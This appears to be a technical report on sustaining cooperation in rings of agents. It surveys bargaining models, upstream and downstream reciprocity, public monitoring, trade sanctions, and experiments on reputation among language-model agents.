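A member's veto is valuable only while nobody can replace that member. If we add an agent D that can do exactly what C does to the earlier case with constant ratios and the limit of 2, B can help either C or D, and either of them can help A.

Under the Nash solution, C worked 1.18 for A and kept 0.42. D would rather work 1.2 for A than be left out, C would rather work 1.3 than lose its place to D, and so on. The bidding stops at 1.6, where whoever closes the cycle does as much work for A as B's help is worth and nets nothing. The core now contains only divisions in which C and D both get 0. A and B still need each other, and if they divide the proceeds by the Nash solution, A nets 1.27 instead of 0.84 and B nets 3.80 instead of 2.53.

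A weaker competitor may have less effect, or none. If a unit of D's help is worth only 1.5 to A, D can offer A at most 2.4 in all. C can match that by working 1.2 and keep up to 0.40. If a unit of D's help is worth 1.2, D's best offer is worth less than what C already provides under the Nash solution, so C need not improve its terms. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, state the corresponding principle for two bargainers, that an outside option changes the outcome only if it is worth more than the bargain would otherwise give. In the ring, A and B hold the outside option jointly. Ray and Vohra aim to extend the Nash solution to groups that can leave together.

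Competing members may keep more of the gains than the core gives them. Binmore and colleagues discuss a seller with one object and two buyers who each value it at 1. The core gives the seller 1, while the Shapley value gives the seller 2/3 and each buyer 1/6. They stress that the result of bargaining depends heavily on how and when the parties can communicate. It matters whether A and B hear both offers at once or must approach C and D in turn. C and D could also agree to take turns closing the cycle, which would restore their joint veto.

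### Holding out

If no member can be replaced, each can refuse to sign until the others improve its share. The refusal is most effective if the member can make it hard for itself to back down, for instance by announcing a minimum share in public or by sending a delegate who has no authority to accept less.

*Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models this tactic for groups of three or more. At the start of each round, every player may declare a share below which it will reject any proposal. Each declaration has some probability of failing, for example because new facts give the player an excuse to back down. A randomly chosen player then makes a proposal. A high demand benefits the player who makes it if the other players' declarations fail. If too many declarations hold, the demands add up to more than there is to share, and the round ends without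 agreement.

If everyone must consent, an equilibrium with wasteful delay always exists. Efficient equilibria exist only if declarations are likely enough to hold and the group is small enough. Delay gets worse with more players. One would expect this from vetoes alone. If each member independently has a one-in-ten chance of asking too much, three members agree in the first round 73% of the time and ten members only 35%.

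In the same model, requiring the consent of all but one player eliminates the inefficiency, because players then compete to be included. This does not work in a simple ring, where leaving anyone out breaks the cycle. The ring needs a spare agent such as D for the same effect, and a long ring may need spare agents at several places.

The experiments that Miettinen and Vanberg cite bear on this only indirectly. One, by Miller and colleagues in 2018, supports the prediction that coalitions include the players who require the least compensation and leave out the others. Members of a ring do not face this kind of pressure. Another, by Agranov and colleagues in 2020, supports a theory in which unanimity does better than majority rule because the amount to be shared varies over time and a majority may settle too early instead of waiting for a larger sum. Delay can therefore be useful in that setting,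 but it is wasteful for a ring whose possible gains stay the same.

### Taking turns to make offers

Even without such commitments, it is hard to predict how three members will divide the gains. In the standard model of bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a cake, and each refusal delays agreement by a round. If both have a discount factor of δ, the only equilibrium in which all threats are credible gives the first proposer 1/(1 + δ) and the other δ/(1 + δ). Both shares approach one half as the players become more patient. Binmore and colleagues show that a close variant, in which each refusal carries a small risk of ending the talks, leads to the Nash solution.

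With three players, the prediction no longer holds. Avner Shaked devised an example, reported by John Sutton in 1986, in which any division can be an equilibrium if δ is at least 1/2. Suppose everyone expects player 1 to propose 0.1 for itself and 0.45 for each of the others. If player 1 asks for 0.3 instead, at least one of the others is offered less than 0.5. Everyone then expects that player to get the whole cake in the next round. That is worth δ today, which is more than the offer, so the player refuses and player 1 ends up with nothing. Player 1 therefore does better to propose 0.1. The same reasoning supports a share of 0.8 for player 1, or a share of 0.

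The trick needs at least two responders. *Binding Agreements I* (Ray 2006) derives the condition δ > 1/(n − 1) for n players in a similar game. With two players δ would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, but with ten it only has to exceed 1/9. The outcome in a long ring is therefore harder to predict, even when its members are impatient. *Multiplayer Bargaining with Delayed Agreement* (Carvalho 2015) proves that agreement may also come after any number of rounds, or never. In the equilibrium without agreement, every player demands the whole cake and rejects anything less. Since the players vote simultaneously, no player can get a proposal accepted if another is going to reject it.

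One response is to assume that players ignore the past and act the same way whenever they face the same offer. In Ray's version, where the first player to refuse makes the next proposal, the proposer then gets a share of 1/(1 + (n − 1)δ). With three players and a δ of 0.9, the proposer gets 0.357 and each of the others gets 0.321. The shares become equal as δ approaches 1. In the ring with constant ratios, equal shares of the 2.53 units would be the Nash solution. Binmore and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify because it requires players to keep expecting a fair offer from someone who has never made one.

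Another response is to change the rules. In the procedure in Krishna and Serrano's *Multilateral Bargaining* (1996), a player who accepts its share can take it and leave while the others keep bargaining. This yields a single, efficient outcome because a player who has left no longer has to care what the others do.

A ring cannot easily use this rule. Maurya, in *A Comment on "Multilateral Bargaining"*, shows that the result fails if the surplus arises only after everyone has agreed, as when a developer needs every plot of land. A cycle of help also depends on everyone's agreement. B may be content to work 2 in return for 1.51 from A, but B cannot leave with A's help while C has not yet agreed to repay A. Somebody outside the ring would have to guarantee B's share. Maurya (2015), in *Multilateral Bargaining with Discrete Surplus*, finds that if the surplus comes in indivisible pieces, such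 as whole favours, and the players are patient, there are again many equilibria, some of them very wasteful. Baliga and Serrano (2001), in *Multilateral Negotiations with Private Side-Deals*, also find more than one equilibrium outcome when responders learn only their own shares.

### Negotiating in smaller groups

If a single large negotiation is so unpredictable, the members might prefer a series of small ones. In *Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining and the Nash Bargaining Solution*, Suh and Wen (2003) model n players who bargain in n − 1 two-person sessions. In each session, one player settles for a share and drops out while the other moves on to the next. The equilibrium is unique and approaches the Nash solution. In a ring, however, the first two members have nothing to divide until the cycle is complete, so the early sessions can only produce promises that depend on the later ones.

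Elliott and Golub study the cost of splitting a group into two halves that negotiate separately. Each half would want to cut its efforts below the efficient level because it would ignore their benefits to the other half. A planner could prevent this with subsidies, and Elliott and Golub prove an upper limit on the amount needed. The limit is the sum of the marginal benefits that each half's efforts bring to the other, each multiplied by the effort that produces it and suitably weighted. Small subsidies can therefore be enough even if the halves benefit each other greatly in total, provided that a little more effort by either half would hardly benefit the other.

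The limit is high for a simple ring. Each member's effort benefits only its successor, and at an efficient outcome the weighted benefit of one more unit of effort equals its cost. If a split separates a member from its successor, the limit therefore includes the whole cost of that member's effort, and any split of a ring separates at least two members from their successors. Networks of several strong cycles joined by weak links are better candidates for splitting, since each cycle can settle its own terms.

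## Reciprocity when agents see only their neighbours

Without a binding agreement, an agent keeps helping only if stopping would leave it worse off in the long run, and ordinary tit-for-tat does not ensure this in a ring. In *The Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (1989), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed versions of tit-for-tat for rings. Under upstream tit-for-tat, an agent helps its successor in the first round, and in later rounds only if its predecessor helped it in the previous round. Under downstream tit-for-tat, an agent helps its successor in the first round, and in later rounds only if that successor helped the next agent in the previous round. To follow either rule, an agent needs to watch only one neighbour.

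### Upstream tit-for-tat

Masuda (2011), in *Clustering in large networks does not promote upstream reciprocity*, restates the upstream model. Suppose all N agents in a ring follow the rule. Each nets b − c in every round, which with a discount factor of δ adds up to

(b − c)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = (b − c)/(1 − δ).

Now suppose agent 1 defects in every round. Agent 2 gets no help in round 1 and stops helping in round 2. Agent 3 stops in round 3, and so on until agent N, who is agent 1's predecessor, stops in round N. By then agent 1 has received help N − 1 times without giving any, for a total of

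b(1 + δ + … + δ^(N−2)) = b(1 − δ^(N−1))/(1 − δ).

Agent 1 does better by following the rule if the first total exceeds the second, which simplifies to

δ^(N−1) > c/b.

Helping costs an agent c now and brings it a benefit b after N − 1 rounds. It is worthwhile if the benefit, discounted over those rounds, exceeds the cost. The same comparison applies to an agent that wants to skip just one round. The table below gives the thresholds when the benefit is three times the cost. Its last column gives the expected number of rounds if δ is the chance of a further round.

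| Agents in the ring | δ must exceed | Expected rounds at that δ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 8.7 |

When the agents' gains differ, each has its own threshold for δ. In the ring with benefit-cost ratios of 3, 0.8 and 2 and efforts of 1, 2 and 1.2, C gives 1.2 and receives 1.6, so it keeps helping only if δ² exceeds 0.75, or δ exceeds 0.87. A gives 1 and receives 2.4, and would keep helping at a δ of 0.65. The ring lasts only if the member with the highest threshold keeps helping, so it needs the least patience when all three earn the same return on their effort. That return is the spectral radius ρ, about 1.69 here, and the condition is then δ^(N−1) > 1/ρ, or a δ above 0.77. Under the Nash bargaining solution, the same ring needs a δ of 0.86, so the members may have to choose between the division they would negotiate and one that is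 easier to sustain.

Sigmund reports that Boyd and Richerson found cycles of help fragile because help returns to the giver so indirectly. Mohtashemi and Mui, in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by social information*, similarly summarise their finding that this kind of reciprocity is unlikely to matter unless groups are relatively small. The thresholds alone hardly justify this pessimism, since ten agents need to expect only about nine rounds. Long rings have more trouble with mistakes and with getting started among defectors.

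### Downstream tit-for-tat

If the agents watch their successors instead, punishment comes much sooner. Agent N sees agent 1 defect in round 1 and withholds its help from round 2 onwards. A permanent defector therefore receives b only once. Following the rule is better if (b − c)/(1 − δ) > b, which simplifies to δ > c/b. The threshold is 0.33 in the running example, whatever the size of the ring.

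The payoffs below are for a ring of three in which A always defects while B and C follow one of the rules.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream: A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Upstream: B | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Upstream: C | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Downstream: A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Downstream: B | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Downstream: C | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The downstream rule reduces A's gain but increases the loss to B, whom A harmed. B continues to help C because C helped A in the first round, even though nobody ever helps B. In a ring of N agents, the defector's successor helps N − 1 times and never receives help.

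The table also shows a more serious weakness. In round 2, C refuses to help A, as the rule requires. B sees only that C refused, so B refuses to help C in round 3. In a longer ring, B's predecessor would then refuse B, and so on backwards around the ring until nobody helps.

C can foresee this. By refusing A, C saves 1 but loses 3 in the next round, the same loss that should have deterred A. Any δ high enough to make defection unprofitable also makes punishing a defector unprofitable, so C does better to help A whatever A has done. But if everyone reasons like C, nobody punishes, and A can defect safely. Sigmund describes the same problem in large populations where players refuse to help anyone with a bad record. Those who refuse acquire a bad record themselves, so they would do better to help everybody, but if they do, exploiters spread.

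An obvious remedy is to excuse refusals that punish a defector. In a ring of three, B can tell that C's refusal to help A is punishment, because B was the one A failed to help. In a ring of four, D punishes A, and C has to judge D's refusal. C would need to know how A treated B, but neither A nor B is C's successor. In this and larger rings, an agent that watches only its successor cannot tell punishment from defection.

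### A single mistake

Suppose all three agents follow the upstream rule and A once fails to help B by accident. B refuses C in the next round, C refuses A in the round after that, and A then refuses B again, so the refusal goes round the ring for ever. In each round two agents help and one does not, so each nets 4/3 per round on average instead of 2. Under the downstream rule a single refusal also circulates for ever, with the same loss per round, but it moves in the opposite direction, with C refusing A and then B refusing C. The agent that made the mistake is the first to lose help in response, whereas under the upstream rule it is the last.

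Further mistakes add further refusals until no help remains. If 2% of intended acts of help fail, agents help less than half the time by round 35. That figure is the same for both rules and for rings of any length, including a pair.

An agent that receives no help under the upstream rule would often do better to help the next agent anyway. If the refusal began as a mistake, the agent can give up 1 to continue the chain and get 3 back after N − 1 rounds. If its predecessor is a permanent defector, it will get nothing back. The agent can't tell from one refusal which case it is in.

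An agent could compromise by overlooking refusals with some probability q. Accidental refusals then die out, but deterrence weakens. Under the upstream rule, a defection has to pass through N − 1 agents before it hurts the defector, and each may overlook it, so the condition becomes (δ(1 − q))^(N−1) > c/b. Under the downstream rule, only one agent has to react, so the condition is δ(1 − q) > c/b.

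Ring length makes a large difference. Suppose δ is 0.99 and 2% of intended acts fail, which multiplies δ by 0.98 in both conditions. The table gives the highest q at which an agent still gains nothing by defecting, and how often agents help in the long run if they all use that q.

| | Refusals overlooked | Help in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream, 3 agents | 40% | 95% |
| Upstream, 10 agents | 9% | 81% |
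| Downstream, any length | 66% | 97% |

At the downstream limit of 66%, an agent that refuses a defector saves exactly as much as it can expect to lose, so it no longer does worse by punishing, but it doesn't gain either.

### Getting started among defectors

A rule that is stable once everyone follows it may still be unable to spread while its followers are rare. Under either rule, a lone follower in a ring of defectors helps once, gets nothing back and ends up with −1. For the rule to spread, its followers must share rings more often than they would by chance.

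Suppose that each other member of a follower's ring also follows the rule with probability r, independently of the rest. Defectors, being the vast majority, meet almost only each other and get 0. Under the upstream rule, an agent receives help in round 2 only if its predecessor and that agent's predecessor both follow the rule, which has probability r². For round 3 it needs three followers behind it, and so on until the whole ring has to consist of followers. If we add up the discounted benefits and costs with a δ of 0.9, followers do better than defectors when r exceeds these values:

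| Agents in the ring | Upstream | Downstream |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

As the ring gets longer, the upstream condition approaches r > c/b, which does not depend on δ. Repetition no longer helps, because an unbroken ring of followers is too unlikely to affect the average. Downstream followers have an advantage, because a predecessor that follows the rule helps them in the first two rounds, whatever their own successor does. Neither rule can begin to spread unless followers tend to be grouped in the same rings.

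### From rings to networks

Real social networks contain many triangles, so help would often return by a short route, and upstream reciprocity might therefore work even in large networks. Masuda extended Boyd and Richerson's model to test this. Each agent divides its help equally among its neighbours. If it receives less than before, it gives correspondingly less to all of them, because it can't tell which neighbour has cut back. Masuda then looked for the lowest δ at which no agent would gain by defecting while everyone else followed this rule.

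Masuda's condition can be interpreted by following a unit of help as each recipient passes it to a randomly chosen neighbour. Let T be the number of rounds the help takes to return to the agent that first gave it. That agent will keep helping if the average of δ^(T−1) exceeds c/b. In a one-way ring, T is always N, which gives the earlier formula.

Three agents who can all help one another keep doing so only if δ/(2 − δ) > c/b. In the running example, δ must exceed 0.5, compared with 0.58 in the one-way ring. If we remove one link, so that two outer agents are connected only through a middle one, the middle agent always gets its help back by the shortest route and needs a δ of only 0.33. An outer agent's help may go to the other outer agent before coming back, so the outer agents need a δ of 0.56, and everyone keeps helping only if δ is above that.

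Masuda calculated thresholds for five types of network with two-way links, first with 20 agents averaging four links each, then with 200 agents averaging six. Some types had many triangles and others few. In some, the agents had equal or nearly equal numbers of links, while the others were "scale-free", meaning a few agents had very many links and most had few. To study the effect of size, Masuda set c/b at 1/3 and generated 100 networks of each random type at each size.

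Triangles lowered the threshold only slightly. The scale-free networks needed a clearly higher δ than the more equal ones. Unless c/b was small, all five types of 20-agent network needed a higher δ than a one-way ring of three. As the networks grew, the threshold seemed to approach 1 in every type except a circle in which agents had links only to those nearest them. Masuda considers this circle unrealistic because most pairs of agents are far apart. In every case examined, once one agent gained by defecting, others did too, until nobody helped.

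The return time T explains most of this. If all agents have the same number of links, T averages exactly N, however many triangles the network contains. Triangles bring some help back sooner, but the rest then takes longer. If the numbers of links differ, an agent with half the average number waits 2N rounds on average. For example, in a scale-free network of 200 agents averaging six links, an agent with three links waits about 400 rounds. These agents have the most to gain by defecting, and one defector is enough to break cooperation.

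The average also doesn't show how little of an agent's help returns by a short route in a large network. If every agent has six links placed at random, only about a fifth does, most of it directly from the neighbour that received it. The rest spreads through the whole network first. A fifth is not enough when c/b is 1/3, so δ has to be close to 1. Masuda points out that one-way links would make cooperation harder still, because neighbours could not return help directly.

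Iwagami and Masuda (2010) had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about scale-free networks. In their model, agents copied successful neighbours, and unequal numbers of links promoted upstream reciprocity. Masuda distrusts comparing payoffs between neighbours in this way, because an agent with few links is playing a different game from a neighbour with many and cannot expect the same payoff by copying it. The newer result rests on the assumption that agents can calculate what they would gain by defecting. Which model applies depends on how agents choose their behaviour, which cannot be determined from the structure of the network.

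### Combining upstream reciprocity with other rules

In most evolutionary models, upstream reciprocity does not establish cooperation by itself. Martin Nowak and Sébastien Roch, in *Upstream reciprocity and the evolution of gratitude* (2007), found that it can do so alongside direct reciprocity, where recipients sometimes return help directly to the helper, or spatial reciprocity, where agents interact mainly with their neighbours and helpers can cluster. Other models that Masuda cites rely on small populations, movement between groups, or agents that tend to meet their own kind.

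*The evolution of cooperation and diversity by integrated indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues, 2023) combines upstream and downstream reciprocity in a single rule. Agents meet at random in a very large population, where everyone knows whether each agent is currently "good" or "bad". An agent that received help in the previous round helps whoever it meets next, while one that did not helps only good recipients.

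In the simplest version, agents become good by helping and bad by refusing. Followers of the rule can then coexist with permanent defectors, making up a share (b − 2c)/(b − c) of the population. With a benefit b of 3 and a cost c of 1, followers are half the population and agents help at a quarter of their opportunities. Unconditional helpers can drift into this mixture and open the way for defectors. Sasaki and colleagues prevented this by leaving an agent's standing unchanged in any round after one in which it received no help, so that it can refuse a bad recipient without becoming bad. The followers' share stays at a half, and help rises to three eighths of opportunities. However, agents that practise only upstream reciprocity can invade this version, because they benefit from the rewards for good behaviour without rewarding anyone else.

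The combination does not carry over to a ring. Suppose B and C help if their predecessor helped them or their successor helped the next agent, and A always defects. B receives nothing but sees C help A, so B helps C. C has received help from B, so C helps A. A collects 3 in every round. Because either condition is enough, the rule repairs a single mistake at once but never punishes a defector. If agents instead help only when both conditions hold, A loses C's help after one round if it always defects, but a single mistake by A also stops all help by round 3.

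*The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2024) lets upstream reciprocity, which it calls generalized, compete with direct and indirect reciprocity. Agents meet in random pairs and can base their decisions on how their current partner treated them before (direct), how that partner treated others (indirect), or how their own last partner treated them (generalized). Upstream reciprocity can sustain full cooperation if δ, here the chance that the same two agents meet again, exceeds c/b. This condition seems much weaker than the one for a long ring, but in a large population each agent has many other encounters between two meetings with the same partner, so the total number of encounters has to grow with the population.

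The equilibrium also allows little forgiveness. With a benefit three times the cost and a δ close to 1, direct reciprocators can overlook up to two thirds of refusals in a population of any size. Upstream reciprocators can overlook up to half in a population of three, but only about 4% in a population of fifty. When Pal and colleagues simulated fifty agents that learned by imitation and could use only upstream reciprocity, the agents ended up defecting, even when the same pairs met often.

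Adding upstream reciprocity to the other two kinds usually reduced cooperation when agents seldom tried new strategies. Direct reciprocators cooperate fully with each other and with any upstream reciprocators who join them. Both groups therefore earn the same, and the upstream reciprocators can take over by chance. Defectors then invade easily. Direct reciprocity restored cooperation when agents tried a random strategy in about a tenth of their updates.

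Pal and colleagues disagree with Nowak and Roch that direct reciprocity promotes upstream reciprocity. They attribute the difference to how the two models treat direct reciprocity. Nowak and Roch's agents use it only to reward help immediately, while their own agents can choose between their experience of one partner and their experience in general. They also did not find the lasting coexistence that Sasaki and colleagues describe, and they attribute its absence partly to the spread of direct reciprocity. Neither finding settles what would happen in a ring, where direct reciprocity is unavailable and so can neither support upstream reciprocity nor compete with it.

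Despite these results, people do pass help on in experiments. Pal and colleagues suggest that the habit may have evolved for reasons other than material payoffs, and cite a neurological study that links it to empathy.

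## Reciprocity when everyone can see who helped

When agents watch only one neighbour, either the required patience rises with the length of the ring or the threat of punishment is not credible. Neither problem arises under public monitoring, where every agent sees what every other agent did. Suppose all N agents help until someone refuses, and never help again after that.

If everyone keeps helping, each agent gets (b − c)/(1 − δ) in total. An agent that refuses gets b in that round and nothing afterwards. Helping is at least as good as refusing if

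(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/b.

The minimum δ does not depend on the number of agents. In the running example it is 1/3, so the agents need to expect only one and a half rounds. By comparison, ten agents who watched only their predecessors needed a δ of 0.89.

The threat is credible because, once everyone expects the help to stop, helping lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and brings nothing in return. No other rule can sustain full help among less patient agents. An agent that never helps always gets at least 0, so no punishment can be harsher than losing all future gains.

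### Patience and the spectral radius

When efforts and benefits differ, each agent compares its own effort with what it receives. If agent i spends e(i) in every round and receives R(i), the same calculation gives

e(i) ≤ δR(i).

In a ring, R(i) is the effort of i's predecessor times the ratio k at which that effort benefits i. If we multiply the n conditions together, the efforts cancel and leave 1 ≤ δⁿk₁k₂…kₙ. The product of the ratios is ρⁿ, where ρ is the spectral radius of the benefits matrix, so the condition is δ ≥ 1/ρ. Conversely, if δ is at least 1/ρ, the mix of efforts that gives every agent the same return ρ satisfies all n conditions. Some pattern of efforts is therefore sustainable exactly when

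δ ≥ 1/ρ.

This report derives the result from Elliott and Golub's matrix; it does not appear in their paper. The weighted sum that proves their Proposition 1 also extends the result to any connected network with linear benefits. Repayment arrives a round late, so it is worth only δ times as much, and the agents in effect face the matrix δB instead of B. Varying efforts from round to round doesn't lower the threshold unless efforts can grow without limit.

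For the ring with ratios of 3, 0.8 and 2, 1/ρ is about 0.59. The table gives the lowest δ at which each member keeps helping.

| Efforts of A, B and C | A | B | C | Whole ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal returns: 1, 1.78, 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Nash solution: 1.51, 2, 1.18 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 1, 2, 1.2 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | none | none |

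With efforts of 1, 2 and 1.2, C keeps helping only if δ is at least 0.75, although A would continue at 0.42. Moving work from C to A would lower the threshold. With equal efforts, C loses in every round and so would not keep helping, however patient it was.

### What it costs to stop all help

The rule punishes agents who did nothing wrong as much as the one who refused to help. If A refuses once, A, B and C each lose 2 in every later round.

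It also makes mistakes very damaging. If 2% of intended acts fail, the first failure ends a ring of three after 17 rounds on average, and a ring of ten after five and a half. The ring's length then does matter, because the condition becomes δ × 0.98^N ≥ c/b. Ten agents need a δ of at least 0.41, which is still modest, but a ring of more than 54 cannot sustain cooperation at any δ.

Another difficulty is renegotiation. After A refuses to help, all three members would be better off if they forgot the refusal and started again. But if A expects them to forget it, the threat no longer deters A from refusing.

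A shorter punishment reduces the damage. If everyone stops helping for one round and then resumes, A gains 1 by refusing and loses 2 in the next round, so the threat works if δ is at least 1/2. With a pause of two rounds, a δ of 0.37 is enough. But B and C still lose as much as A during the pause, and all three would gain by cancelling it.

### Justified and unjustified refusals

Only C, A's predecessor, can punish A by withholding help. In a longer ring, the other agents could only refuse their own successors, who have done nothing wrong. Targeted punishment therefore depends on C being willing to refuse A, and on nobody punishing C for doing so.

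Rules based on "standing" achieve both. In the version used here, an agent is in bad standing if its last act was to refuse a successor in good standing, and in good standing otherwise. Each agent helps its successor if the successor is in good standing and refuses if it is not. If A refuses B once, the payoffs are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: A refuses B | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Round 2: C refuses A | −1 | 2 | 3 |
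| Round 3 onwards | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A saves 1 in the first round and loses 3 in the second, so the threshold is again c/b for a ring of any length. C's refusal is justified, so C keeps its good standing and saves 1. C would lose by agreeing to forgive A, so renegotiation is also less of a threat. But the outcome is hardly fair, because B never recovers its loss and C comes out ahead despite having lost nothing.

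When everyone can see who helped, mistakes no longer spread. If 2% of intended acts fail, agents help 96% of the time in a ring of any length, and they need a δ of 0.34. Forgiving versions of downstream tit-for-tat reached 97%, but only at a level of forgiveness where agents had no positive reason to punish anyone.

Simpler reputations lack this advantage. Under "image scoring", every refusal damages an agent's reputation, whoever the recipient was. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) point out in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* that an agent then never has a strict reason to help only partners with good images, because its own future does not depend on the partner's image. Standing provides that reason, but they object that it requires too much information, because judging an agent means knowing how its partners behaved, how their partners behaved, and so on without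 end.

The objection is weaker in a ring with public monitoring. To judge whether C was justified in refusing A, the others need to know A's standing. If A helped B in the previous round, A was in good standing and C's refusal was unjustified. They have to look further back, at B's conduct towards C, only if A refused B. They can stop at the first agent that helped, which is usually one or two steps away.

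Clark and colleagues propose a record that counts only a player's own defections. When two players meet, both cooperate if each has fewer than some fixed number of defections. This gives strict incentives only if a player gains sufficiently more by defecting against a defector than against a cooperator. The harm to a player's record can then outweigh the gain from defecting against a good partner but not against a bad one. In a ring, refusing to help saves exactly 1 whatever anyone else does. For payoffs of this kind, Clark and colleagues find that records of a player's own conduct cannot robustly support cooperation, at least when players meet at random.

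### Third parties in international trade

Trade between countries can have the same circular structure. Maggi (1999), in *The Role of Multilateral Institutions in International Trade Cooperation*, models three countries that repeatedly set import tariffs. A tariff benefits the importing country, partly by lowering the price that foreign sellers receive, but it harms the exporting country more. An importer therefore helps the exporter by keeping its tariff low. In the extreme case, A imports only from B, B only from C, and C only from A. If A raises its tariff, B cannot retaliate, because B buys nothing from A.

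Maggi compares two ways of punishing a violation. No trade liberalisation survives in the triangle if only the two countries involved return to high tariffs, but some survives if the third country also raises its tariff against the violator. This requires A's gain from raising its tariff to be at most δ times its loss when C raises its own, a condition of the same form as e(i) ≤ δR(i) above.

Third-party sanctions help because trade between pairs of countries is unbalanced, most of all in a ring, and not just because they make punishment harsher. When trade between each pair is balanced, these sanctions achieve nothing extra. A country that expects both partners to punish it will cheat both at once, so its gain doubles along with its loss.

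Side payments can only partly replace third parties. Suppose B pays A for each act of help. A will keep helping only if the cost c is at most δ times the payment, and B will keep paying only if the payment is at most δ times the benefit b of the help. Together these conditions require c ≤ δ²b. In the running example, this raises the minimum δ from 0.33 to 0.58.

Maggi also finds that third-party sanctions can be limited, and that they are needed only when a stronger country commits a violation against a weaker one. The sanctions must be more severe when the imbalance between the two is greater. If each country has many partners, each third country's share of the punishment becomes negligible. In a ring, one predecessor has to carry out the whole punishment, although it benefits from doing so.

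The evidence from trade disputes is indirect. Maggi notes that members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) had never explicitly imposed collective sanctions. In 1951, members of its forerunner, the GATT, did threaten the United States over import quotas on dairy products that came mostly from the Netherlands. Maggi argues that such threats may have deterred strong countries from abusing weak ones. But sanctions would also have been absent if no country had been willing to impose them.

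The WTO cannot enforce agreements itself. In the model, it verifies violations and tells third countries about them. Tariffs are easy to see, but outsiders may not notice that a safety standard or a purchasing rule favours domestic firms. A government might also block an investigation. Maggi shows that this need not reduce cooperation if the WTO can publicise the obstruction and the government gains nothing from obstruction except escape from punishment.

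### Messages in place of sight

Without such an institution, the agents have to report refusals themselves. The rule that any refusal ends all help then fails. If only B knows that A refused, B would rather keep quiet, since B would lose 2 in every later round by reporting it. Under the standing rule, B neither loses nor gains by reporting A.

Agents who pass the news on may also lie. Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, examines when patient agents can overcome this problem. A folk theorem states that sufficiently patient agents can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each agent more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. In Benso's model, agents see only their neighbours' actions and can talk only to their neighbours. The theorem holds for all suitable payoffs if and only if removing any one agent leaves the network connected. Any two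 agents then lie on a common cycle, so news can travel between them by two routes, and a single liar cannot block both.

To expose lies, each agent attaches a fresh random number to every message. Only its neighbours receive that number directly. If an agent spreads a false report, a neighbour that knows it is false sends the liar's number round the cycle in the other direction. An agent that has received the report rejects it if the two numbers match. An agent that is not a neighbour would have to guess the number to discredit a true report. The method assumes that at most one agent departs from the plan in any round.

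It is also slow, because agents accept a report only after enough repetitions. Benso allows 1 + (m − 3)(2m − 3) rounds for the news to reach everyone, where m is the length of the longest cycle. In a ring of ten, that is 120 rounds. If agents stopped all help only then, one of them could defect for 121 rounds before losing anything, and deterring it would require a δ of 0.991, compared with 0.89 for upstream tit-for-tat. Benso designed the method to work for any network that passes the connection test, so a ring could probably use a faster one.

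In this model, linked neighbours can watch and talk to each other, but the links don't restrict payoffs, which can depend on actions in any way. The theorem therefore covers a ring in which help runs only one way.

The theorem does not cover rings where information also runs one way, so that each agent learns only whether its predecessor helped and can talk only to its successor. Some cooperation can still survive. If A refuses B, B's complaint can pass from agent to agent until it reaches A's predecessor, which then refuses A. The complaint takes as long to arrive as a chain of refusals would under upstream tit-for-tat, so the required δ still rises with the length of the ring, but the agents in between still get help. A's predecessor also cannot safely invent a complaint as an excuse to refuse A, because its own predecessor knows which complaints it passed on.

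Any agent that passes complaints along can drop one or make one up, and the others have no second route by which to find out. No agent gains by doing this, so honest reporting is an equilibrium. But a single careless or malicious agent can protect a defector or cut off help to an innocent agent.

### Reputation among language-model agents

Recent experiments test whether AI agents use public information in this way, but they pair or group agents at random instead of arranging them in a fixed ring. In a random population, anyone who meets a defector can punish it, and an agent that one partner wrongly refuses may get help from the next. In a ring, each agent depends entirely on one predecessor. The cooperation rates below therefore do not predict how often the same agents would sustain cooperation in a ring.

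In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had nine language-model agents play a game for 36 rounds. In each round, one agent could give up 1 unit of payoff so that another agent received 5. No pair met twice, and each agent decided only four times whether to help. The researchers prompted the agents to maximise their own long-term payoff, with a discount factor of 0.99, in a game without a fixed end. In one condition, the recipient then published a message about the donor, in a tone ranging from praise to harsh criticism.

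The four models that the researchers class as reasoning models never helped without these messages, but helped in 69% to 100% of cases with them. When the agents knew which round would be the last, these models almost never helped even with messages, as backward induction predicts.

Zhu and colleagues also varied the discount factor. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, the theoretical threshold is 0.2. The table shows how often agents helped when they could publish messages.

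| Model | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4% | 36% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2 | 52% | 65% | 73% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The first two models follow the theory closely. GPT-4o mini, which the researchers class as a chat model, ignores the discount factor and helps even when that isn't in its interest. The figures are averages over five runs with models from 2024 and 2025, and some of the middle ones vary widely between runs. The prompts also gave the agents considerable guidance, with a note that messages might affect how others treated a donor and an explanation of how to check for an equilibrium. Removing that explanation left DeepSeek's and o4-mini's cooperation at 100%, but lowered Kimi-K2's from 73% to 46%.

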